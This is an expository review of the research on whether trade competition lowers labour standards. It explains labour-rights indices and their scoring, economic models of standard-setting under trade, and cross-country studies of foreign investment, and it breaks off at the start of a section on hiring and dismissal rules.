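# Does trade competition drive a race to the bottom in labour standards? The empirical evidence

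## What the race-to-the-bottom claim says and how labour standards are measured

In a race to the bottom in labour standards, countries lower protections for workers because their competitors have lowered theirs, or because they expect their competitors to do so. "Labour standards" covers both the rules that protect workers and the conditions workers actually get. Reformers, unions and some governments have worried about such a race since the nineteenth century. In 1919 this worry contributed to the founding of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes international labour conventions and monitors whether member states keep them. The worry is also one reason many trade agreements now include labour provisions.

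Researchers could test the claim properly only from the mid-2000s, once yearly data on workers' rights existed for most countries. Their findings conflict. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, interpreted their results for developing countries as evidence of a race, mainly in enforcement. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, found no sign of one among export competitors. The disagreement arises partly from statistical method and, more fundamentally, because the claim can mean several things and the available measures of labour standards are rough.

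The French statesman and financier Jacques Necker set out the logic of the race to the bottom in 1788, two centuries before the data used to study it. He argued that a country that alone abolished the Sunday day of rest would gain an advantage over its neighbours, but would lose it once they did the same, leaving workers everywhere without their Sunday. The ILO's founders included a related idea in the preamble to its constitution, which describes one nation's failure to adopt humane conditions as an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs. Unions and sympathetic governments later tried to add a "social clause" to the multilateral trade rules, which would have made market access depend on basic labour standards. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi recount that these attempts have failed so far, though numerous preferential agreements between smaller groups of countries do include labour provisions.

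### Four links

The claim is easier to test as a chain of four links, any of which could turn out to be false:

1. Weaker standards cut firms' costs, by enough for firms to care.
2. Investors or buyers respond, by moving factories or orders towards places with weaker standards.
3. Governments react to rivals' cuts with cuts of their own.
4. Standards end up lower than they would have been without the competition.

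The links in the race-to-the-bottom claim depend on one another less than the metaphor suggests. Much of the debate concerns foreign direct investment (FDI), which is investment that gives a foreign firm lasting control or influence over a business, such as building or buying a factory. Even if labour standards had no effect on where FDI goes, governments might still compete to weaken them because, as Davies and Vadlamannati point out, politicians need only believe that investors want weak standards. A finding that investment does not respond to labour standards would therefore weaken the claim but not refute it.

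Evidence that governments copy each other's labour standards does not by itself establish a race to the bottom. Workers who see better conditions across the border may demand the same at home, and standards would then rise together. To distinguish this from a race to the bottom, a study must measure whether standards rise or fall, as well as whether they move together.

The hardest link to test is the comparison with a world without such competition, since nobody can observe that world. Falling standards alone do not show that competition is the cause, because governments also have domestic reasons to weaken unions. Competition can also harm workers without making standards fall. A government that wants to raise standards may hold back for fear of losing orders, which leaves workers worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is called regulatory chill. Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin,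 writing about environmental rules in 1998, thought that nobody could prove chill, since doing so would mean hearing "the bell that does not ring". Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi think an indirect test is possible. If governments tend to raise standards after their rivals do, some cases of inaction were probably chill, assuming that unions were pushing for improvement all along and fear of competitors was holding governments back.

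Some researchers instead expect a climb to the top, in which trade or foreign investment raises labour standards. One proposed mechanism is the California effect, in which exporting countries move towards the standards of the countries that buy from them.

### Which standards, and on paper or in practice

The term "labour standards" covers two kinds of protection. Collective rights are the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Cost-bearing standards are rules that raise a firm's costs directly, such as limits on hours, overtime pay and dismissal protection. The difference matters for the first step in the race-to-the-bottom claim, because an overtime rule costs the firm money from the day it applies, whereas the right to form a union costs money only if workers use it and win something. A government that wanted to please investors might well cut one kind and leave the other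 alone. It might also suppress unions for reasons unrelated to trade, since unions organise voters and protests as well as wage claims.

Much of the cross-country research concerns collective rights, partly for convenience. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi chose union rights because the data were better, and they leave wages, hours and workplace safety for others to study. A result about unions therefore does not necessarily apply to working hours.

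The other distinction is between laws and practices, or between the rights granted by statute and those that governments and employers respect and enforce. Blanton and Blanton (2012), in *Labor Rights and Foreign Direct Investment*, give an example from Thailand. Before privatising its petroleum services, the Thai government decertified the union there, on the ground that privatisation changed the industry's "legal status". Thai workers could have had the same general right to organise before and after, but these workers no longer had a union. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi prefer data on practices because a competitor cares about what a factory next door can do in practice, whatever the law is there.

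### How the indices work

Researchers cannot observe respect for labour rights directly, so they build measures of it from documents. The measures below are the most common in the literature.

| Index | What it covers | Scale | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucera-Mosley | Collective rights, laws and practices | 37 weighted violations | 1985–2002 |
| CIRI (Cingranelli-Richards) | Workers' rights, from one source | 0 to 2 | 1981–2011 |
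| WorkR | Seven labour rights, laws and practices | Five levels, 0 to 4 (best) | 1994–2010 |
| OECD employment protection | Laws on dismissal and temporary contracts | 0 to 6 (strictest) | from 1985 |
| Cambridge Labour Regulation Index | Labour law generally | 0 to 1 (most protective) | from 1970 |
| ILO indicator 8.8.2 | Collective rights, laws and practices | 0 (best) to 10 (worst) | 2015–2024 |

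The Kucera-Mosley index is a yearly series that the political scientist Layna Mosley and her colleague Saika Uno built from a template by David Kucera of the ILO. Davies and Vadlamannati describe the procedure. Coders look for 37 kinds of violation, 21 of which concern the law, in six groups: basic liberties connected with unions, the right to form and join them, other union activities, collective bargaining, strikes, and rights in export processing zones (areas where exporters enjoy special rules). The evidence comes from the US State Department's annual human rights reports, two ILO supervisory committees and the yearly survey of the main international union confederation. A violation counts once in a year, however often it appears in the sources, and is weighted for seriousness using weights supplied by experts. The index does not cover minimum wages, employment benefits or working conditions.

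CIRI is much simpler. It scores each country 0, 1 or 2 using only the State Department reports. The current *WorkR Dataset* (Barry, Cingranelli and Clay 2021) is more detailed and records seven separate rights, but its measure of union rights still has only five steps. Union rights can deteriorate a good deal before a country's score changes, and the decline then appears in the data as a sudden drop.

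Coders for the OECD and Cambridge indices read statutes rather than reports of abuse. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, scores rules such as notice periods, severance pay and limits on temporary contracts, and averages the results. The Cambridge index grew from five countries in 2007 to 117 by 2016, and those 117 produce over 95 per cent of world output. It covers dismissal, working time, forms of employment contract, worker representation and strikes. Both indices track cost-bearing standards well, but they are not much use for detecting a government that leaves its labour code intact and stops sending inspectors.

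### One country and one year, scored

The ILO's indicator, which serves as number 8.8.2 among the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goal indicators, is the best documented of the six, and it is possible to follow a score from start to finish. Trained lawyers read six kinds of ILO report and complaint. For countries that have not ratified both of the ILO's core conventions on unions and bargaining (numbers 87 and 98), they also read the relevant national legislation. They check the texts against a list of 180 criteria and enter a 1 where they find a violation and a 0 where they do not. Each 1 then takes a weight from a survey of labour-law experts. In the ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the statisticians work through an invented country with 15 violations:

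| Area | Violations found | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties, in law | 1 | 1.93 |
| Civil liberties, in practice (killings, other violence, arrests) | 3 | 5.77 |
| Forming and joining unions, in law | 3 | 5.34 |
| Forming and joining unions, in practice | 3 | 5.39 |
| Other union activities, in law | 3 | 5.12 |
| Collective bargaining, in law | 1 | 1.66 |
| Collective bargaining, in practice | 1 | 1.84 |
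| Total | 15 | 27.05 |

The ILO multiplies the total by 10 and divides by 95, a ceiling it set above the highest observed totals of around 80. The country scores 27.05 × 10 / 95, or 2.85.

The weights make little difference to the score. In this example, they range from 1.59 for interference with a union's finances to 2.00 for the killing or disappearance of trade unionists, so a killing counts only about a quarter more than financial interference. Because every entry is a 0 or a 1, one killing counts the same as twenty. The score therefore mainly measures how many kinds of violation a country commits, and only loosely how bad they are. The ILO makes an exception for countries that ban independent unions and collective bargaining altogether, in law and in practice, and adds 3.5 points to their scores. Without that addition, a country with no unions to harass might look better than one whose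 unions are under attack.

Despite such limits, the approach has a fair reputation. Two outside surveys of labour-rights measures, one of them for the US Department of Labor, ranked Kucera's original list ahead of its competitors, according to Kucera and Sari, who developed its successor.

### The trend since 1985

Collective rights have worsened on nearly every measure. Davies and Vadlamannati plot the Kucera-Mosley index for developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and find that both laws and practices declined, with practices declining faster. WorkR shows deterioration in many countries between 1994 and 2010.

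The ILO's latest figures, in the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), run to 2024. The world average, with each country weighted by its labour force, worsened from 4.54 in 2015 to 4.88 in 2023, then improved slightly to 4.83 in 2024. That is a deterioration of 6.4 per cent since 2015, or 12.9 per cent if every country counts equally. A typical violation adds about 0.19 points in the ILO's scoring, so the worldwide change is equivalent to about one and a half extra kinds of violation in the average worker's country. The decline has been gradual, and between 2023 and 2024 the score did not change in 80 per cent of countries.

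The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which brings together national union federations, publishes a yearly index. It sends questionnaires to 340 unions, checks the answers and national laws against 97 indicators worth one point each, and rates countries from 1 (best) to 5+. The newest edition, ITUC (2026), gives average ratings of 2.80 for Europe and 3.72 for the Americas, the worst for either region since the index began. Europe's average was 1.84 in 2014, according to the ITUC's release for the previous edition, which Scoop carried as *Workers' Rights Collapse Across The World* (2025). Only eight countries now hold the top rating, compared with 18 about a decade ago. Comparisons over this period need some care because ITUC (2014) covered 139 countries and the current index covers 151.

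This decline is weak evidence that trade competition drives a race to the bottom, though it doesn't rule one out. Eastern and South-eastern Asia, where much of the world's export manufacturing takes place, has the worst ILO score of any region, at 7.33, but its score worsened by only 0.48 points between 2015 and 2024, compared with 0.87 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Sub-Saharan Africa improved a little. The least developed countries worsened by 1.02 points and the developed regions by 0.45. The causes ITUC gives for its recent downgrades are mostly domestic, such as President Milei's anti-union programme in Argentina and the Panamanian government's campaign against the construction workers' union. ITUC is a campaigning body and its accounts are partisan, but it would have no obvious motive for leaving out foreign competition.

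### Reading a falling score

A worsening score may also partly reflect better reporting. The ILO scores a blank entry as 0, the best possible mark, so a country the supervisors know little about will look good. It will look worse as information improves, even if nothing changes for its workers. The ILO attaches a warning to countries whose documents may contain too little information. It also says the indicator is not meant for comparing member states, because reporting duties differ between those that have ratified the core conventions and those that have not.

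Davies and Vadlamannati note that workers who become more aware of their rights may file more complaints, so recorded violations can rise even as the law improves. They respond that the laws in their data also got worse, which an increase in complaints would not explain. This answer seems reasonable but incomplete, because closer scrutiny can also reveal defects in old laws that earlier reports missed.

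Sources also disagree about which end of a scale represents better labour rights. Davies and Vadlamannati treat a high Kucera-Mosley total as respect for rights, and report that rich countries reach 76.5. Blanton and Blanton treat 76.5 as the worst possible score. The ILO defines 10 as the worst score on its own indicator, but Our World in Data's *Level of national compliance with labor rights* (2026) describes higher values of the same series as higher compliance. Anyone relying on that description would mistake the decline in compliance since 2015 for progress.

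Two indices of the same right can disagree. Blanton and Blanton report a correlation of only 0.20 between CIRI and the Kucera-Mosley index among developing countries, which means that one index accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. They attribute this partly to CIRI's reliance on one source, where the other index uses several. In their reading, CIRI also captures the legal framework but not how far it is respected. Its three-step scale hides differences too, since a country scored 0 and a country scored 1 may simply have different problems. They add that counting strikes would be no better, because a year without strikes can mean either that workers are content or that they are afraid to strike.

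Davies and Vadlamannati report the same figure, 0.20, for a different comparison, between the laws half and the practices half of the Kucera-Mosley index. Here the low figure probably reflects more than measurement error, since one would expect it if many governments pass good laws and then ignore them. Agreement between indices can also mislead. The ITUC adapted its list of 97 indicators from Kucera and Sari's work, so a decline in both the ITUC and ILO indices is weaker evidence than a decline in two independent indices would be.

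### Statistical terms

Most of the studies use a country panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. Researchers can use a panel to see how labour rights in Mexico changed when other conditions there changed. A single year's data would only let them compare Mexico with other countries, such as Sweden.

Country effects make that comparison strict by giving every country its own baseline, which removes anything about it that stays constant, such as its legal tradition or geography. Year effects remove whatever changed in all countries in the same year, such as a world recession or a new style of State Department report, so they are a good defence against the reporting problem. But if competition lowered standards in every country in the same year, year effects would remove that too.

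To find out whether governments follow one another, a researcher needs a number for what a country's competitors are doing. This is the rivals' average standard, the weighted average of other countries' labour standards, with more weight on closer competitors. Statisticians call it a spatial lag. In Davies and Vadlamannati's main version the weights come from the size of each economy:

rivals' average for country *i* = sum, over every other country *j*, of (GDP of *j* ÷ total GDP of all countries except *i*) × score of *j*

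Suppose a country has two rivals whose labour standards are scored on a scale where higher is better. One has a GDP of 300 and a score of 20, and the other has a GDP of 100 and a score of 30. Their average score, weighted by GDP, is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 30, or 22.5. A 4-point cut by the larger rival lowers the average by 3 points, while the same cut by the smaller rival lowers it by 1. The choice of weights therefore reflects an assumption about which countries compete with each other. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi weight by the similarity and volume of exports instead of GDP, so a change in China's standards counts for more in Cambodia's average than a change in Cambodia's standards does in China's.

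If there is a race to the bottom, a country's labour standards should fall when its rivals' average falls. But if Cambodia reacts to Vietnam while Vietnam reacts to Cambodia, a simple correlation cannot separate the two effects. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of a cause that the outcome could not have produced. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use the rivals' level of democracy and the ideology of their governments. A change of government in Hanoi may alter Vietnamese labour practices but is unlikely to result from Cambodian ones. If Cambodian standards then move with the part of the Vietnamese change that the new government explains, the influence probably ran from Vietnam to Cambodia. This inference requires that politics in Hanoi affect Cambodian workers only through Vietnamese labour standards. It fails if democracy itself spreads from one neighbour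 to the next and brings stronger unions with it.

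## What economic models predict

Economic models predict that trade competition will lower labour standards, raise them or leave them unchanged, depending on the models' assumptions. The result depends largely on how easily buyers can switch from one country to another and on who ultimately pays for labour protections.

### A worked example

Suppose a country exports shirts at $10 each, of which $2 is labour cost. A new limit on working hours adds 5 per cent to labour cost, or 10 cents a shirt. If the factories pass this on in full, the price rises by 1 per cent. The effect on sales and jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, sales fall by about 4 per cent, and an industry with 10,000 workers loses about 400 jobs.

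Whether a government would accept that loss depends on what happens to the 400 workers and on whose interests it puts first. If they find other work at three-quarters of their old pay, the limit is worth having as long as the other 9,600 value it at a little over 1 per cent of their pay. If they find no work, the others must value it at about 4 per cent. A government that cares only about export revenue would reject the limit in either case, because revenue falls by about 3 per cent.

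Now suppose that every exporting country already has the limit, that workers value it at 2 per cent of their pay, and that anyone without a job in the shirt industry is unemployed. A government that scraps the limit alone gains about 400 jobs and removes a protection worth the pay of 200 workers, so scrapping it looks worthwhile. If all its rivals do the same, shirts become 1 per cent cheaper everywhere, and sales grow only to the extent that people buy more shirts overall. If the elasticity of total demand for shirts is 1, each country gains about 100 jobs but still loses a protection worth the pay of 200 workers. This example illustrates Necker's argument about Sunday. No government can avoid a loss by keeping its limit, because it would then lose about 300 jobs to the others.

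The example assumes that foreign buyers pay the whole cost of the limit. In practice, workers may bear some of it through lower wages, and the models below differ mainly in how they treat this.

### Working conditions

Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, let wages adjust. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and firms assign each task to the country where it costs least. Chance determines which tasks each country does well. Workers value better conditions, such as breaks, clean toilets and a bearable temperature, but these raise the labour needed for every task by the same proportion. The model leaves out improvements that also raise output, such as better lighting, because they involve no trade-off.

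In a country closed to trade, employers compete for workers by offering the cheapest package of pay and conditions that workers will accept. Workers' satisfaction is ξ(w) + μ(κ), where w is the wage and κ the quality of conditions. The cheapest package satisfies

w × ξ′(w) = κ × μ′(κ)

The left side is the satisfaction workers get from a given percentage rise in pay, and the right side is what they get from the same percentage improvement in conditions. Im and McLaren assume that the left side falls as pay rises and the right side falls as conditions improve. When wages rise, conditions therefore have to improve until the two sides are equal again, so richer workers get better conditions without any law. A closed country's government can't make workers better off with stricter rules, because employers already offer the mix of pay and conditions that workers prefer, and workers would bear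 the full cost of any change.

Trade changes this in two ways. Countries concentrate on the tasks they do best, so incomes rise and employers offer better conditions. Governments also gain a reason to demand more than employers offer. A stricter rule makes the country's labour less productive and so, in effect, scarcer, which raises the price that the rest of the world pays for it. Wages then fall by less than the rule costs, and foreigners pay the difference. When N countries trade and all are equally different from one another, a 1 per cent improvement in conditions lowers the wage by

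ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N per cent

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when countries can replace each other more easily. If the elasticity of substitution between countries is 4, ρ is 0.75. Workers then give up 1 per cent of their wages for the improvement in a closed economy, 0.875 per cent with one trading partner and 0.775 per cent with nine. Protection gets cheaper as more countries join, and standards climb. The saving does not disappear in a crowded world economy because each country keeps a niche in which it is the cheapest.

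The result reverses in Im and McLaren's model of a rich "North" and several "Southern" countries that are all good at exactly the same tasks. When the first Southern country opens to trade with the North, its conditions improve. Each additional Southern country then makes them worse, partly because competition for the same tasks pushes down wages, and workers on lower wages want less protection. A government that tightens its rules also loses tasks to its neighbours, so it can pass less of the cost to the North. With the same elasticity, and a North that starts out the same size as a single Southern country, a 1 per cent improvement in conditions lowers workers' wages by 0.875 per cent when there is one Southern country and by 0.996 per cent when there are ten. As the number grows further, Southern wages and conditions fall towards their pre-trade levels, though never below them, and the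 North keeps all the gains.

Competition from Vietnam could make labour standards in Bangladesh lower than they would otherwise be, but still higher than they would be without trade. Whether this counts as a race to the bottom depends on which comparison is used.

The distinction between similar and different competitors seems plausible. Im and McLaren cite research on South Korean firms with foreign subsidiaries, which reacted to steep minimum-wage rises in 2017 and 2018 by cutting jobs at home and moving some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries in East Asia. This is suggestive at best, because nearby countries are not always similar. Mexico experienced both kinds of competition at almost the same time. The North American Free Trade Agreement tied it to the United States, a very different economy, while China's entry into world trade exposed it to a similar competitor. Other scholars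 have partly blamed Chinese competition for weak Mexican labour protection in those years, and have credited trade relations with the United States for later gains, such as legal protection against compulsory pregnancy tests. Im and McLaren accept that nobody can prove causation here. The later gains may also owe more to American pressure than to rising incomes, the mechanism in the model.

Im and McLaren's most surprising conclusion is that governments in open economies set standards above the efficient level, even where similar competitors are driving standards down. The efficient level is the one workers would choose if their own country paid the whole cost. Employers in the model provide that level, so anything stricter is excessive. This conclusion depends on the assumption that workers know what conditions they are accepting and can go elsewhere. That assumption fits badly with the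 Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,136 people, since few garment workers can inspect a building's structure or afford to quit. Im and McLaren mention a model by Nancy Chau in which bad conditions persist, although they harm both workers and output, because they make it harder for workers to look for another job. If employers often offer conditions below the efficient level, a government that requires more than they offer may be correcting a failure. The prediction about similar competitors probably still holds, because it depends on wages and on who pays, not on whether employers start from the efficient level.

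### Bargaining rights

The cost of collective rights to a firm depends on bargaining, so they need a different model. This bargaining is modelled in Im and McLaren (2021) and its companion paper, *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, which was published in a journal in 2026. After a multinational firm builds a factory, it bargains with workers over what the factory earns above its running costs, which economists call a quasi-rent. The firm cannot take the factory away, so workers with strong rights can claim a share of the quasi-rent.

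In the model, governments first announce how strong bargaining rights will be, which fixes the workers' share. Firms then decide whether to enter the industry, learn what it would cost them to operate in each possible host country, and choose one. They build and bargain only after that. Stronger rights get workers more from each firm that comes, but fewer firms come. Some firms also stay out of the industry, which leaves consumers everywhere with less variety.

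In the model, cheaper transport and communication do not change workers' rights. Critics of globalisation expect them to weaken those rights, because governments then have more investment to lose. Firms do move more tasks to the host countries, and multinationals account for a larger part of those countries' income. But competition passes the savings on to consumers as lower prices, so the total quasi-rent is the same in money and buys more. A government's potential gains and losses from strengthening rights grow in the same proportion, so the balance between them stays the same.

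That result depends on the convenient assumptions that consumers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, however cheap these become, and that firms charge a fixed percentage over cost. If lower prices led consumers to spend a larger share on these products, the amount at stake would change, and the effects would probably not cancel exactly.

By contrast, the workers' share falls to zero as the number of host countries grows without limit. Suppose a typical quasi-rent is 100 and the cost of operating in a given country varies between firms over a range of 200. If one government raises the workers' share by one percentage point, the model's formula implies that it loses about 1 per cent of its firms when there are two host countries, and about 22 per cent when there are fifty, because nearly every firm then has a close alternative.

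This is the clearest race to the bottom in any of the models here, but the result describes a limit as the number of hosts grows indefinitely, so it can't be used to estimate how far rights would fall if the number went from 50 to 60. It also assumes that the hosts are equally good at the same tasks, differing only in how well they happen to suit each firm, and that the world economy stays the same size as their number grows. If new hosts brought new customers, or skills that the others lacked, the pressure to reduce rights would presumably be weaker.

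Im and McLaren think that the model may be biased towards finding a race to the bottom, because in it stronger bargaining rights can only repel firms. In reality, some firms may like these rights, for instance because they help to produce a skilled workforce or protect a brand. The model also makes an odd assumption that arguably biases it the other way. Bargaining rights serve only to take income from foreign firms, so a closed economy would have no use for them, and any rights that exist under trade count as an improvement on isolation. In many countries, however, unions grew up bargaining with domestic employers.

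### Large and small exporters

The models discussed so far cover only exporters that are small or of average size. *The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom* (Chau and Kanbur 2001, published as a journal article in 2006) examines what happens when some are large. Exports of a single product often come from very few countries. For example, Chau and Kanbur cite a figure that five Asian countries once supplied 96.9 per cent of American soccer ball imports.

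In their model, two large exporters and many small ones sell the same product to the North, and each chooses a high or a low standard. The high standard benefits workers directly but raises labour costs, so the country produces and exports less. Its net gain is

log(direct benefit ÷ cost) + (share of income spent on imports) × (rise in the log of the export price)

Chau and Kanbur assume that the cost of the high standard exceeds its direct benefit, because otherwise every country would adopt it. A country therefore gains from adopting it only if the export price rises enough to make up the difference. A small exporter always chooses the low standard because it cannot affect the world price. A large exporter can raise the price by holding back output, and the larger it is, the more it gains from doing so.

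A large exporter's response to its rival's standard depends on the shape of the Northern demand curve. Suppose total exports are 60 units at a price of 50, and each large exporter exports 5 fewer units if it adopts the high standard. The table compares two demand curves that give the same price as each other when both exporters keep the low standard, and also when both adopt the high one.

| Shape of demand | Price rise from adopting if the rival's standard is low | Price rise from adopting if the rival's standard is high |
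|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50 to 55 (10 per cent) | 55 to 60 (9.1 per cent) |
| Constant elasticity | 50 to 54.5 (9.1 per cent) | 54.5 to 60 (10 per cent) |

If the standard is worthwhile only when the price rises by at least 9.5 per cent, a country facing a straight-line demand curve adopts it only if its rival does not, so one country ends up with the high standard and the other with the low one. If demand has constant elasticity, a country adopts the standard only if its rival does too, so both end up with the same standard, high or low. Extra low-standard output from small exporters such as Honduras or Myanmar lowers large exporters' standards under constant elasticity but raises them under a straight-line curve. Both curves are common in applied work, and Chau and Kanbur conclude that researchers would have to estimate the right one for each product.

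When both large exporters are stuck with low standards, an agreement to raise them together can benefit both. The agreement is easiest to sustain if the two are patient and similar in size. A Northern tariff fixed in advance makes undercutting less profitable and so supports higher standards. But if the North chooses its tariff after seeing the exporters' standards, it can take the whole gain from the higher export price, and every exporter then chooses the low standard. Chau and Kanbur think the second case is more realistic.

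The model's result on size does not fit collective rights well, because Eastern and South-eastern Asia has a poor ILO score and is home to several very large exporters. The model fits cost-bearing standards better, but even there it assumes that governments treat a labour rule partly as a way of limiting output, and few governments would recognise that as their motive.

### Trade rules and the incentive to undercut

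In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, Bagwell and Staiger (2001) consider domestic producers that compete with imports. They argue that trade agreements themselves create the incentive to weaken standards for these producers, and that better rules could remove it.

Without a trade agreement, a government that wants to keep out imports can raise its tariff, so it has no reason to distort its labour standards for that purpose. Tariffs end up too high because part of the cost falls on foreign exporters, who have to accept lower prices. Suppose the government promises its trading partners to cut the tariff on shoes from 20 to 10 per cent. It can no longer use the tariff to protect its shoemakers, but it can drop their overtime rules, which lowers their costs and wins back some of the market. Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger, in *It's a Question of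 Market Access*, compare weakening labour standards in this way to subsidising domestic producers.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) already has a partial remedy. A member can bring a "nonviolation complaint" if another member's policy change takes away market access that the two had negotiated, even if the change breaks no explicit rule. If the complaint succeeds, the other country must offer compensation or accept an equivalent loss of access abroad. A government that expects this gains nothing by dropping the overtime rule. However, only 14 of more than 250 proceedings between 1947 and 1995 centred on such complaints, and none explicitly concerned labour or environmental standards. Bagwell and Staiger reply that the threat of a complaint may restrain governments even if nobody files one.

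The remedy also works in only one direction. If the government tightens the overtime rules, its shoemakers' costs rise and more imports come in than it had agreed to. It cannot raise the tariff above the promised maximum to make up for this, so it may put off the reform. This is regulatory chill, and Bagwell and Staiger concede that it gives fears of a race "an element of truth". Their solution would let the government raise the tariff just enough to keep market access at the agreed level. They reject a social clause because punishing trading partners for low standards would not prevent the sales a country loses by tightening its own rules.

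"Efficient" here means efficient by the governments' own objectives, so a government that cares little for its workers would choose low standards efficiently. The model also contains only two countries, which is a more serious limitation for the debate about developing countries. If Bangladesh weakens its factory rules to win American orders from Vietnam, it has not closed its own market to anyone, and Vietnam has lost nothing that Bangladesh promised it. Nonviolation complaints therefore offer little help against competition between exporters for the same customers, which is the kind that worries most critics. Bagwell and Staiger also admit that the trade displaced by a change in domestic rules is hard to measure.

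### How to tell the models apart

Each model makes at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Model | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Im and McLaren, working conditions | A country's conditions worsen when a similar exporter joins world trade and improve when a different one does |
| Im and McLaren, bargaining rights | Collective rights do not respond to cheaper cross-border production, but weaken when the number of host countries becomes very large |
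| Chau and Kanbur | Among exporters of the same product, those with larger market shares have higher standards |
| Bagwell and Staiger | After agreeing to cut tariffs, governments weaken or delay standards in industries that compete with imports, and do so less where partners can claim compensation |

Davies and Vadlamannati report that governments match their rivals' cuts, but this evidence does not distinguish between most of these predictions. Suppose two countries each set their standard at 20 plus half of the other's. Both settle at 40. If more trade lowers the 20 to 15, both settle at 30, and if it raises the 20 to 25, both settle at 50. In all three cases, a researcher would find that each country changes its standard by half as much as its rival does. Im and McLaren make this criticism of earlier research. They use regressions to look for the shift directly and find little effect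 in either direction.

The prediction about similar and different competitors is perhaps the most useful, but it is hard to test because comparable data on working conditions are lacking. All four models assume that firms or buyers respond when a labour standard raises their costs.

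## Studies of where firms invest and buy

Most early research found that foreign investors did not prefer countries with weak labour standards, and several studies found that they preferred countries with strong ones. *A Race to the Bottom?* (Olney 2013), a later study of mostly rich countries, found that American firms do respond to the rules on hiring and dismissal. The response was strongest for production that firms could most easily have located elsewhere. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different standards and kinds of investment.

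### Comparisons between countries

The economist Dani Rodrik carried out one of the first careful tests in 1996. Brown (2000) reviews it in detail in *International Trade and Core Labour Standards* and presents it as a model for such work. Rodrik's measures of labour standards included the number of ILO conventions a country had ratified, its level of democracy, its child labour laws and their enforcement, the legal working week, paid leave and union membership.

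Rodrik first examined labour costs. Among countries with similar income per head, a proxy for productivity, introducing child labour laws or enforcing them better was associated with labour costs $4,849 to $8,710 higher per worker. Rodrik doubted that child labour law alone could make so much difference, and thought the measure was probably a proxy for labour standards in general.

These higher costs had little visible effect on exports. Rodrik measured how far each country specialised in textiles and clothing, the classic labour-intensive exports. Across the whole sample, the legal working week was the only labour standard with a clear link to specialisation, and countries with longer weeks specialised more. When Rodrik divided the sample into richer and poorer countries, child labour was also linked to specialisation in some versions of the analysis. Contrary to what critics of globalisation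 would expect, countries with weak democratic institutions and more child labour attracted less American investment in the 1980s than others did.

The OECD's *Trade and Labour Standards* (1996) found no evidence that countries with low standards exported more successfully than countries with high ones. It also compared the prices American importers paid for 39 textile products from 28 countries. Goods from France, Germany, Italy and Japan, where workers had full union rights, cost much more than goods from the 24 developing countries. The four rich countries still had a large share of the American market, presumably because they sold different products. Among the developing countries, prices were fairly uniform even though union rights varied widely, so the OECD inferred that these rights have little effect on export prices.

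That inference is weaker than it looks. If importers can buy similar cloth from many countries, every exporter has to charge roughly the same price, so an exporter with lower labour costs would benefit through larger orders or higher profits. The finding on export performance is better evidence, because larger orders would show up in export performance.

South Korea and Taiwan are partial exceptions. Both relaxed their restrictions on unions in 1987, after which wages rose quickly and exports weakened. The OECD attributes this mainly to other changes, such as rising currencies, but accepts that freer unions and a labour shortage may together have raised wages and slowed exports for a time.

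The OECD's *International Trade and Core Labour Standards* (2000) found no robust evidence that countries with low core standards were a haven for foreign firms. Core standards are collective rights and protection from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Apart from China, countries that did not respect them received a very small share of the world's foreign investment. However, many of these countries would probably have received little investment whatever their labour standards, since multinationals invest mainly in large, rich and fast-growing markets.

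Kucera tested the link between investment and collective rights using the index that later became the template for the Kucera-Mosley series. Olney describes the result as a positive correlation between labour standards and investment, while Teitelbaum, in *Measuring Trade Union Rights Through Violations Recorded in Textual Sources*, reports no statistically significant relationship. Both descriptions could be accurate if the estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Either way, investors showed no sign of preferring countries that violate union rights.

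Teitelbaum repeated the test because an index that counts violations can score countries that ban unions too well. Kucera had already given the worst possible score to countries with certain general bans. Teitelbaum applied similar corrections more widely, for example to countries that permit only works councils, which employers often dominate. He also added countries and control variables, tried other measures of investment, and still found no significant link.

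Busse, in *Do transnational corporations care about labour standards?*, found that higher labour standards went with larger inflows of foreign investment.

### What such comparisons can miss

Most of these studies are cross-sections, which compare different countries over a single period. They cannot easily show how investment would respond if one country changed its standards. Suppose a rich country with strong standards receives $100 billion of foreign investment a year, a poor country with weak standards receives $10 billion, and either would receive 5 per cent more if it weakened its standards. Both governments then have a reason to weaken them, even though a comparison of the two countries shows far more investment where standards are strong.

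Researchers control for income, population and other characteristics, but only those they can measure. Rodrik warned that economists understood the causes of foreign investment much less well than the causes of trade, so his equation might have left out something important. Using democracy as a measure of labour standards adds to the difficulty. As Teitelbaum points out, investors may like the secure property rights and the rule of law that often come with democracy, but dislike its political uncertainty. Neither preference is much evidence of whether they object to unions.

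The bias can also run the other way. Brown describes research by Sarosh Kuruvilla on Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and India, where governments restricted labour rights as part of a strategy to promote exports. Investment and growth were high in the early stages. A study that found more investment where rights were weak might therefore be measuring the success of the whole strategy. Brown suggests using only the part of a country's labour standards that its economic and social conditions do not predict, and notes that nobody had yet done so.

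Following countries over time can reduce these problems. *Foreign Direct Investment and Labor Rights* uses a panel of investment flows to 82 developing countries and finds significantly more investment in countries that respect labour rights. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came only from comparing countries at one moment. But investors could still be responding to other changes that governments tend to make when they improve labour rights.

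### Hiring and dismissal rules

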